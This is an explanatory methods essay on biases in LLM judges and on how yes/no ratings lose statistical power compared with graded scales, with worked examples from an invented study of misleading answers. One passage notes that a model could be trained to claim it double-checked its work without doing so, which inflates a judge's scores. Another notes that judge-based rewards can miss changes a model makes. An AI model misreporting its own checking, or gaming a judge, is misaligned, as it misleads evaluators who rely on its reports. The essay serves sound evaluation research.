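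LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. Scores could differ widely between models from the same developer, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 (+0.226) and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 (+0.024).

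These scores depend on a quality match made by two LLM judges, whose own ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The baseline also removes less bias than Yang and colleagues suggest. They count each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline measures how often the judge reaches a firm verdict, not which style it favours. A judge that favours bullet points and writes many of them would still appear to prefer itself. Whether a judge favours its own answers or just their formatting hardly matters to a team comparing two models, because one side benefits either way, but it does affect the fix. Removing the formatting would help with a preference for bullet points but not with a preference for the judge's own phrasing.

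Self-preference disappeared in one experiment with tighter controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing prose. The models then scored the selections, including their own, from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included it was 0.18 points, although self-preference was not significant in a statistical model that let the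 effect vary by judge. This result does not rule out self-preference in ordinary studies, because prose gives a judge far more of its own habits to react to than a list of chosen sentences does.

It is also unclear whether more capable models show less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used reference judgments to account for quality, found less self-preference in larger models, but Yang and colleagues found no clear relation with capability. A team therefore has to test the judge it plans to use.

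Checklists do not remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The overestimate reached nearly 11 points when the small Gemma-4B judged itself. Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. Criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer follows an instruction, produced comparatively little bias.

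In the invented study, one model produced both arms, but one arm may still resemble the judge's writing more than the other. Developers often train models on text from other models, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a resulting bias called preference leakage, in which a judge gives higher scores to a model that learned from text by the judge or a related model. If the team's training examples came from the judge's family, the treated arm would sound more like the judge and could score higher for that reason alone.

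### Author labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Each judge rated 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, which the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Every selection appeared once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as being from "another language model". Changing the label shifted the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The true author made a difference of 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

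All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to the others. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the others, by 0.34 points. A repeat with research proposals found a smaller shift in overall quality scores, 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and a slight shift in the opposite direction for feasibility. Differences in quality can't explain these shifts because the same text appears under both labels.

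Other labels work similarly. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an unchanged answer, or added a note that most reviewers had found it helpful or unhelpful. Across the seven types of cue they tested, negative cues lowered scores more than positive ones raised them.

A label causes unequal error when it differs between the arms. This can happen by accident, for example if the judge's prompt contains a file name such as "baseline_answers" or if one model's answers include its name. One cue in the experiments by Xu and colleagues was a statement that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined". A treatment that trains a model to write that it has double-checked its work could have the same effect on a judge, even if the model did no checking.

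### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems write an answer, have a judge score it, revise it and submit it again. If the earlier score stays in the judge's prompt, it can pull the new score towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also contained a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5.

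Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The texts had not changed and the earlier scores were random, so text quality cannot explain the drop. But the experiment does not show that the earlier score alone caused it, because the prompt also gained the fields about revision and attempts. For one text examined more closely, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

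Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect when a judge sorted messages into three categories, with human labels as the correct answers. On 219 messages that a compliance system had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when they showed it a wrong label as the earlier verdict. Of 222 messages that the system had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without the system's label and 11.3% with it.

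Anchoring would bias a comparison between a model that answers once and a system that revises its answers after feedback, because only the revising system has earlier scores that could be left in the judge's prompt. A 14-point drop in that system's pass rate would more than cancel a real improvement of 10 points. The experiment tested only low earlier scores, so it does not show how much a high one would help.

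### Position in a pair

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. Soumik tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and found position-bias scores of at most 0.04 for all of them. This is a mild test, because a tie is the obvious verdict when the answers are identical. Norman and colleagues found a much larger position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of those five judges.

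Reversing the order of two different answers is a more demanding test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this with eight judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, changed 14.7%. A judge that switches from A to B as often as from B to A has no position bias on average, but its verdicts on close pairs are partly arbitrary.

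Researchers assign each answer's position, so the treatment doesn't affect it. Position bias favours one arm only if that arm appears in one position more often than the other. Randomising the order, or judging every pair in both orders, prevents this.

### Repairs that need no human ratings

Soumik tested the usual form of order swapping, in which the judge rates each pair in both orders and the study records a tie if the verdicts differ. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised agreement with human votes by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, it lowered accuracy for every judge, by as much as 11.1 points for GPT-4o, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. That loss matters less for a win rate that counts a tie as half a win than for a study that needs the right answer in each pair. In such a win rate, a pair whose winner changes with the order adds half a win to each arm, the same result as averaging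 the two runs.

Removing labels and earlier scores is easy, and it is safer than telling the judge to ignore them. In one test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning to disregard the earlier score left GPT-4.1's drop almost unchanged, at 0.46 points instead of 0.43. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. In the compliance task, the same kind of warning stopped accuracy from falling.

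An answer's style can still identify its author after the name is removed. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that leading models can distinguish their own text from others' without a label. They found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the whole text could reverse it. Paraphrasing is also risky in a study of misleading answers, because it may drop the caveat that made an answer acceptable.

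A team can choose a judge unrelated to either arm. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

Stripping the markdown from every answer before judging removes formatting differences with little downside, provided that formatting is not part of what the study is meant to measure. Length is harder to control. A statistical adjustment can estimate what the result would be if the answers in both arms were equally long, but if the treatment works by adding missing information, the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

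Changes to the judge's prompt have mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the style bias of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik's most successful strategy on MT-Bench combined step-by-step reasoning with a list of criteria and order swapping. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. Better agreement with people is therefore not evidence that a particular bias has gone. None of the strategies reduced length bias consistently across judges.

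Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

Two other methods adjust the scores instead of the prompt. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how much a judge's scores move when an answer's formatting changes, then compress the scores and add random noise scaled to that movement. This limits how far such changes can move the final scores, but the guarantee covers only a fixed set of answers and biases no larger than those measured. Noise that averages zero also doesn't change the expected gap between two arms, so an arm that gained from its formatting would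 keep an advantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *UDA*, adjust judges so that they disagree less with one another. This can help when each judge has its own bias, but reducing disagreement doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as favouring markdown.

### Stronger judges and repeated runs

A stronger judge usually reacts less to irrelevant features. In the audit by Yang, Hou and Yang, adding a fixed string of harmless padding produced a length bias of 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, those that were more accurate on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the order was reversed (correlation of −0.96). But even the better judges changed more than a tenth of their verdicts.

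A newer version is not necessarily a stronger judge. Going from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but no MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it on any of the four datasets. A different judge came first on each of the three pairwise datasets. Most of the judges in these experiments are also older than the best models of late 2026, so their exact scores may not carry over. The label experiment is among the more recent, with judges such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and every judge in it still scored the same work higher when it was labelled as the judge's own.

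Repeated runs of one judge added little in the audit, as in the work of Zhang and Martinez. On LLMBar, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated Qwen3 runs and at 0.66 to 0.71 across repeated runs of the MiniMax models. A majority vote over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy by only about 2 points.

### Why panels help less than expected

A panel of different models should do better, since one judge's mistakes might be another's correct verdicts. How much better depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the error of a single judge has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of k judges is then

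(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With nine independent judges, the correlation r is 0 and the variance falls to 1/9, or 0.11. With r = 0.391, it falls only to (1 + 8 × 0.391) / 9 = 0.46. Since 1 / 0.46 is about 2.2, the nine judges reduce the variance about as much as two independent judges would. A hundred judges with the same correlation would reduce it about as much as 2.5 independent judges.

The 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

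The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel on three others, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a team can identify the best judge only if it already has correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel still outperformed a typical member. More elaborate voting rules added little. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers to weight the judges.

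Choosing models from different companies did not make the errors independent either. Pairs from the same family had correlations only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli's tasks were classifications and choices between two answers, so the correlations may differ for ratings of long, open-ended text.

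For a difference between two arms, the direction of each judge's bias also matters. Averaging the scores of Soumik's five judges reduces the preference for length to +0.18, because some judges favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones. The preference for markdown is still +0.53, because all five favour it. A panel would therefore reduce the bias somewhat when a treatment lengthens answers, but much less when it adds bullet points. Self-preference should also shrink if only one member of the panel is related to an arm, although a team could avoid that bias more simply by leaving that judge out.

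### Which biases matter for a given comparison

A team can usually rule out several of these biases from the design of its study, before it collects any ratings.

| Comparison | What may differ between the arms | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts for the same model | Length and formatting | Strip the markdown; compare the lengths |
| Models from two developers | Closeness to the judge's own writing, style | Use a judge unrelated to either model |
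| A model before and after further training | Length, tone, and closeness to the judge if a related model wrote the training text | Check who wrote the training text; rejudge altered copies |
| A single answer and a revised answer | Earlier scores, labels, claims of careful revision | Keep scores and labels out of the judge's prompt |
| Any two arms judged in pairs | Position, if one arm usually comes first | Judge both orders |

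In the invented study, the judge sees one unlabelled answer at a time, so position, labels and earlier scores cannot favour either arm, but formatting, length and similarity to the judge's own writing still can. The team can estimate the effect of formatting with the formula at the start of this section. The team takes 100 answers, copies each one without its headings and bullet points but with the same words, and has the judge rate both versions. The difference in flag rates between the two versions is the first factor in the formula. The team gets the second factor by counting how many answers in each arm use such formatting.

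If the judge flags the formatted versions 2 points less often and the arms differ by 10 points in how often they use formatting, the distortion is about 0.2 points, which the team can ignore if the measured difference is 7 points. With the numbers from the earlier example, the distortion is 6 points, nearly as large as the measured difference. The same test works for any feature the team can change without changing whether an answer is misleading, but it cannot detect a bias towards a feature nobody thought to test.

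## What a yes/no rating leaves out

A yes/no rating loses information even when the judge makes no mistakes, because it treats seriously and mildly misleading answers alike. This loss is in addition to the shrinkage that a judge's errors cause.

### The cutoff model

Statisticians usually describe the loss with a cutoff model. Each output has some degree of the property, in this case how misleading it is. The rating records only whether that degree is above a cutoff (yes) or below it (no). The cutoff depends on the prompt's wording and how the judge interprets it. Asking whether an answer is "seriously misleading" sets a higher cutoff than asking whether it is "misleading", but the team cannot see where either cutoff is.

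Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply this model to LLM judges in a form that comes from educational testing. They assume that the verdict depends on an underlying score, which is the output's true degree plus random noise, and that the judge reports only the band in which the score falls. A five-point rating has four cutoffs between its bands. A binary rating has one, so the model becomes

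probability of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (degree − cutoff)))

An output exactly at the cutoff gets a yes half the time. The number a describes how sharply the judge separates outputs above the cutoff from those below it. When a is large, wrong verdicts are rare and occur mostly close to the cutoff. The model can be useful even if no such score exists inside the judge.

Suppose the team could measure how misleading each answer is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the yes/no rating has a cutoff of 5. In the control arm of the invented study, 150 of the 500 answers are above the cutoff. If the training lowers 100 of those from 9 to 6, the average falls by 0.6 points, but no verdict changes, so the rate stays at 30%.

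Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose the training lowers the scores of 40 answers from 9 to 3 and raises 40 others from 4 to 6. The average falls by 0.32 points, but the rate again stays the same. Because both arms answered the same questions, the team could find these 80 answers by comparing the verdicts question by question, but not from a single rate per arm.

Finally, a small improvement in every answer moves few of them across the yes/no cutoff. If each answer becomes 0.4 points less misleading, one that started at 5.3 changes from yes to no, while those that started at 5.5 or 9 stay at yes.

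The rating also exaggerates some differences. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with four people on a scale split at the median. The split makes two people near the middle look different because they are on opposite sides, and two people further apart look equal because they are on the same side.

### How many more answers a study needs

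The cost of small shifts is easy to calculate if the degrees follow a normal distribution. Assume that they do in both arms, with the same standard deviation, and that one arm's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Assume also that all answers are independent and that the team wants 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If it could measure the full scale without error, it would need

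2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 answers per arm

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a binary rating and yes rates of p1 and p2 in the two arms, it would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

The table gives the results for three cutoffs, first with perfect ratings and then with the judge from the invented study, assuming its error rates are equal in both arms.

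| What the rating records | Yes rates in the two arms | Answers per arm, perfect rating | Answers per arm, judge with J of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | – | 390 | – |
| Cutoff at the lower arm's mean | 50% and 57.9% | 620 | 1,270 |
| 5% of the lower arm above the cutoff | 5% and 7.4% | 1,550 | 6,690 |
| 1% of the lower arm above the cutoff | 1% and 1.7% | 4,560 | 68,700 |

The underlying shift is the same in every row. When only 1% of answers are above the cutoff, a perfect binary rating needs almost 12 times as many answers as the full scale. The imperfect judge needs far more than that because its false alarms far outnumber the real cases, and it measures rates of 10.7% and 11.2%.

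The number of answers needed also depends on the direction of the change. If the control arm has a rate of 5% and the training lowers the average by 0.2 standard deviations, the rate falls to 3.3%, and the team needs about 2,030 answers per arm, compared with 1,550 for a rise of the same size.

Under the same assumptions, the 10-point difference in the invented study, from 30% to 20%, corresponds to a shift of 0.32 standard deviations. The team would need about 160 answers per arm with the full scale, 290 with perfect binary ratings and 630 with its judge's binary ratings. It has 500 per arm, which gives it a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

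For small shifts, the fraction of the information that a binary rating keeps is

efficiency = (normal density at the cutoff)² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of outputs above the cutoff. The density measures how closely outputs crowd around the cutoff, and therefore how many of them a small shift carries across. The denominator is the random variation of a yes/no result. The efficiency is highest with the cutoff at the mean, where it equals 2/π, or 64%. It is 22% when 5% of outputs are above the cutoff and 7% when 1% are.

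Extra grades recover much of the loss. With the cutoffs in the best positions, the efficiency is 81% for three grades, 88% for four and 92% for five, so three grades would reduce the number of answers needed from 620 to about 485. Harrell (2018) similarly finds that a clinical trial with an ordered outcome can detect smaller effects than one of the same size and power with a binary outcome. These gains depend on the rater using the extra grades accurately, which needs to be tested for LLM judges.

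The last column of the table may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a flawless answer as one just below the cutoff. In the cutoff model, most errors occur near the cutoff, where they increase the required sample size less. If the cutoff is at the mean and a J of 0.70 comes entirely from normally distributed noise in the judge's score, the team needs about 780 answers per arm, not 1,270. A real judge probably makes both kinds of error, since it can also flag a sound answer for its style.

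### The case against splitting a scale

Statisticians have warned for decades against dichotomizing scales, or splitting them in two. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived the same efficiency formula for correlations. If researchers split one of two normally distributed variables at its mean, the correlation falls to 0.798 of its original value and the share of variance explained falls to 0.637 of its original value (2/π by his derivation, though his abstract prints 0.647). To detect a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power, a study would then need 133 cases instead of 84. If the split were one standard deviation from the mean, it would need more than twice the original 84. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare a split at the median to discarding a third of the data, and add that the loss can be quite small with four or five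 groups.

Larger samples could make up for the loss, but researchers do not seem to enlarge them enough. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study of 21,435 clinical trials that Erik wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. The two thirds of trials with a binary outcome were larger on average than those with a numerical outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This fits what the formula predicts, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of splitting a scale, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments and some of the binary outcomes were never numerical.

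People who split scales have offered several defences, and most apply equally to LLM judges. One is that if a judge's scores out of 10 are noisy, a yes/no rating may seem to better reflect how crude the measure is. Cohen replied that the split keeps the existing measurement error and adds a new one, because it treats everyone on the same side as equal.

When a result gets stronger after a variable is split in two, the increase may be due to chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 with a true correlation of 0.30, and splitting one variable at the median raised the measured correlation in 2,430 of them. They therefore reject the argument that a split makes a test conservative, so that a difference which survives it must be especially strong.

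Medical researchers also use splits to show that an effect is large enough to matter. They count patients whose improvement reaches a set threshold as "responders". In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) argue that this method can be much less efficient and still not achieve its main purpose. A treatment that moves many patients from just below the threshold to just above it will produce many responders, even though it has helped each of them only a little.

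Altman and Royston warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference and often makes chance findings look significant. A team does much the same thing if it tries five wordings of a yes/no prompt and reports the one that shows the largest difference between its arms.

### Stretches that change no verdict

A binary rating also leaves the spread of the scores unknown. If the scores are normally distributed, the yes rate depends only on how many standard deviations the cutoff is above or below the average. Suppose one arm has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, on a scale without end points. In both arms, 31% of the answers are above a cutoff of 5, so binary ratings at that cutoff can't distinguish the arms, however many are collected. The second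 arm is less misleading on average, but 6.7% of its answers are above 9, compared with 0.6% in the first.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) calls the change from one of these distributions to the other a stretch. A stretch multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same factor, here 2, so no score crosses the cutoff and no verdict changes. Cole is mainly concerned with training that uses a judge's verdicts as the reward, where a model could change in ways that don't affect its reward. Asking about more criteria doesn't solve this, because the scores on each binary criterion can also be stretched without changing the verdicts.

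Cole proves that a third grade solves this problem if the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. If the judge in the example could also answer "partly misleading" for scores between 3 and 5, it would give that grade to 38% of the answers in the first arm and 19% in the second. The two cutoffs give two equations, which are enough to determine both the average and the spread. A fourth or fifth grade is not needed to determine them, but it does raise the efficiency calculated earlier.

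Cole tested the idea by training a small model on mathematics problems (MATH), university-level science problems (SciBench) and the medical test HealthBench. A larger model from the same family judged the answers. For MATH and SciBench, the larger model graded seven criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the binary version counted 0.5 as a fail. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early answers from each of these two datasets, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for 14 stretches in total.

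The distribution of binary verdicts stayed exactly the same under all 14 stretches, as the proof requires. With three grades, a test on 1,024 answers had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting each stretch. These chances are upper limits, because Cole gave the test the exact distributions before and after each stretch, which a real team would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces one.

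Cole's model also treats ordinary improvement as a rise in one shared quality that lifts all the criteria together. Compared with assuming no change, this predicted the changes during training better on MATH and SciBench, though only approximately, and worse on HealthBench. Cole suggests that medical tasks may be so varied that the criteria improve separately. The proof about the third grade does not rely on a shared quality, but it does rely on fixed cutoffs, and on MATH and SciBench the estimated cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise would explain.

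Any scale with a limited number of grades, including one with three, misses changes within a grade. Even a continuous score cannot distinguish real improvement from a change that raises every criterion in the same proportions, such as a confident style that a judge mistakes for competence. Cole constructed two versions of a model that had identical grade distributions across all seven criteria but differed in predicted accuracy by 18 percentage points. Four searches through actual training outputs found no natural case of this kind, so it may be rare. Detecting one would take outside evidence, such as an answer key or a reading of the responses.

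### Do binary ratings capture only large differences?

Binary ratings can capture small differences, but a study with 500 answers per arm may miss them. With perfect ratings and the cutoff at the mean, such a study has 80% power only for shifts of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, which is a difference of 9 percentage points in the share of yes ratings.

Very large samples are one exception. A company with logs of real conversations could collect 50,000 answers per arm, enough for the same study to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, or less than one percentage point. But a judge's bias of one percentage point towards one arm could by itself produce a difference that small.

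The rule also fails when many outputs lie close to the cutoff. Suppose 200 of the 500 control answers score between 5.0 and 5.2, and the training lowers every score by slightly more than 0.2 points. At least 200 answers then change from yes to no, and the rate falls by 40 percentage points or more. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the shift is only about 0.1 standard deviations. A comparison of averages would need roughly 1,500 answers per arm to detect it, while the yes/no rating would need about 20. The yes/no rating thus makes a change that users would hardly notice look very large. Cohen considered such distributions uncommon in the social sciences, but they may be more common among answers from one language model, which often repeats the same phrases and caveats.

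Binary ratings can detect a difference that a comparison of averages would miss. A reader's comment under Erik's post describes two groups with almost the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. With the cutoff half a unit below the average, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below it. A study would need 443 people per group to detect this difference in rates, but about 39 million per group to detect the difference in averages. Erik replied that it is partly a matter of opinion whether to call such a finding spurious. For a safety team that wants to know how many answers are bad enough to cause harm, the rate may be the right measure.

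Some properties really are yes or no, and a yes/no rating of them discards nothing. Senn, who criticizes splitting scales, accepts in *Disappointing dichotomies* (2003) that classifying patients as cured or not cured, or alive or dead, can be natural. For language models, equivalents might be whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer names the correct option. Even so, binary data carry little information per case. Another comment on the post cites a study of 3,000 births which claimed that attractive parents have more daughters. A baby's sex is binary, but the study would have needed about 100 times as many births to detect any plausible difference.

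MacCallum and colleagues insist that whether a property has real categories should be tested. "Misleading" is probably both a category and a matter of degree, since many answers contain nothing misleading and the rest vary in how misleading they are. Medical trials that count migraines or seizures have the same problem, because some patients have none. Erik suggests that in such cases it can make sense to analyze the share of patients with none and, separately, the number among the rest. A team could likewise compare the share of answers with any misleading content, and then how serious the misleading ones are. The second comparison needs care, because the training may have changed which answers are in it.

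### Why "no difference found" does not show equality

Suppose the judge makes no errors and flags 25 of 500 answers (5%) in each arm. The measured difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. On a normal scale, the treated arm's average could be anywhere from about 0.35 standard deviations lower to 0.22 higher. A drop of 0.35 would be a larger improvement than the one in the invented study.

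A study of this size would usually miss a real but small effect. If the arms differ by 0.2 standard deviations, with rates of 5% and 7.4%, perfect ratings of 500 answers per arm give a statistically significant result only 36% of the time. With the judge from the invented study, that falls to 12%. The team should therefore expect a null result whether or not the training works.

Collecting more ratings narrows the interval, but only for the difference in rates. Two arms can have the same rate even if the failures in one are much more serious. To check for this, the team can take the questions on which both arms got a yes and ask people to compare each pair of answers without knowing which arm they came from. If they usually find the treated answer less misleading, the training has reduced the harm in a way that the yes/no rating could not show.

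## Yes/no ratings against finer scales

A finer scale can recover what a yes/no rating leaves out only if the judge uses the extra grades accurately. Researchers who prefer yes/no ratings doubt that the judge does, and they have three reasonable arguments.

### The case for two grades

A yes/no rating has one boundary to define, while a five-point scale has four. A prompt can define an answer as misleading if it would leave the reader with a false belief that matters to their decision. Defining what separates a 3 from a 4 is much harder, and where the prompt is vague, the judge applies a standard that the team cannot see. Some answers could fairly get either grade, so the judge and a human can disagree without either being wrong.

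Judges and humans also agree more often when the scale has fewer grades. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems that write long research reports. Human experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each of 101 tasks, and nine annotators graded the 303 reports. The judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The yes/no version counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

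Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with the macro F1 score. A grade's F1 score combines the judge's precision and sensitivity for that grade, and macro F1 is the average over all grades. Across three judges, macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Removing partial credit did not change the order of the three systems. Gemini's system met 67.7% of the weighted criteria with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart.

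The remaining argument is mathematical: yes/no ratings need weaker assumptions to get the direction of a difference right. With equal errors and a positive J, a yes/no difference keeps its direction, as the attenuation formula implies. With three grades, equal errors are not enough, even if the judge picks the right grade more often than any other. Suppose a judge grades answers as 0 (not misleading), 1 (partly misleading) or 2 (seriously misleading), with these error rates in both arms:

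| True grade | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Average grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 85% | 1.80 |

In the control arm, 20% of answers are partly misleading and 20% seriously misleading, so the true average is 0.60. In the treated arm, 50% are partly misleading and none seriously, so the true average is 0.50. The judge's averages are 0.70 for the control arm and 0.75 for the treated arm, so a real improvement appears as a decline. This happens because the judge often mistakes partly misleading answers for seriously misleading ones, and the treated arm has more partly misleading answers. More data would not fix this, and the team would need to know how the judge's errors are spread across the grades.

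This advantage of yes/no ratings is limited because the team still has to choose the question. If the team asks whether answers are misleading at all, the true rates are 40% without the training and 50% with it, so the training has done harm. If the team asks whether they are seriously misleading, the rates are 20% and 0%, so the training is a success. A yes/no judge would get the direction right for whichever question the team chose, but the team would not learn the other result.

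### Why fewer grades agree more

Part of the rise in agreement comes from merging grades. When two grades merge, every pair of verdicts that matched before still matches, and some that differed now match too. Raw agreement therefore cannot fall, and with only one grade it would be 100%. In the following invented example, a human and a judge each grade 100 answers on one criterion.

| Human grade | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partly | Judge: not satisfied | Total |
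|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 45 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Partly | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Not satisfied | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |

The two agree on 65 answers and have a macro F1 of 0.57. If "partly" counts as "not satisfied", they agree on 75 and macro F1 rises to 0.74, although no verdict has changed. Sharma and colleagues found about the same rise. Macro F1 rises here because the judge is poor at recognising the middle grade, which has an F1 of only 0.30. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, from 0.40 to 0.49.

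A team comparing two arms needs to know which version detects a difference with the fewest answers. Suppose that training moves 10% of all answers up one grade and that the judge makes the errors in the table in both arms. Counting the three grades as 0, 0.5 and 1, the study needs the following number of answers per arm for 80% power at the 5% level:

| Rating used | Raw agreement | Answers needed if training moves "not satisfied" to "partly" | Answers needed if training moves "partly" to "satisfied" |
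|---|---|---|---|
| Three grades | 65% | 2,180 | 3,410 |
| "Partly" counts as not satisfied | 75% | 4,280 | 3,140 |
| "Partly" counts as satisfied | 83% | 1,730 | 6,070 |

The rating with the highest agreement is the best choice for one kind of change and by far the worst for the other, while three grades come second for both. A yes/no rating does somewhat better than three grades if its cutoff is where the change happens, but needs nearly twice as many answers if it is not. A team that cannot predict where on the scale its training will have an effect should probably use three grades, even though agreement will be lower.

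Judges can also agree more because they stop using part of the scale. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess plans in which a model calls a series of software tools, scoring four aspects of each plan as 0, 0.5 or 1. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time when they could see a correct plan and 92.6% of the time when they could not. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the prompt, which told judges without a correct plan to give a 1 by default, so their verdicts bunched at the top. Although the judges agreed more without the correct plan, all six were further from a rule-based scorer's results on hard tasks attempted by the weakest model, by 2.6 to 8.4 points out of 100.

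### What finer scales add

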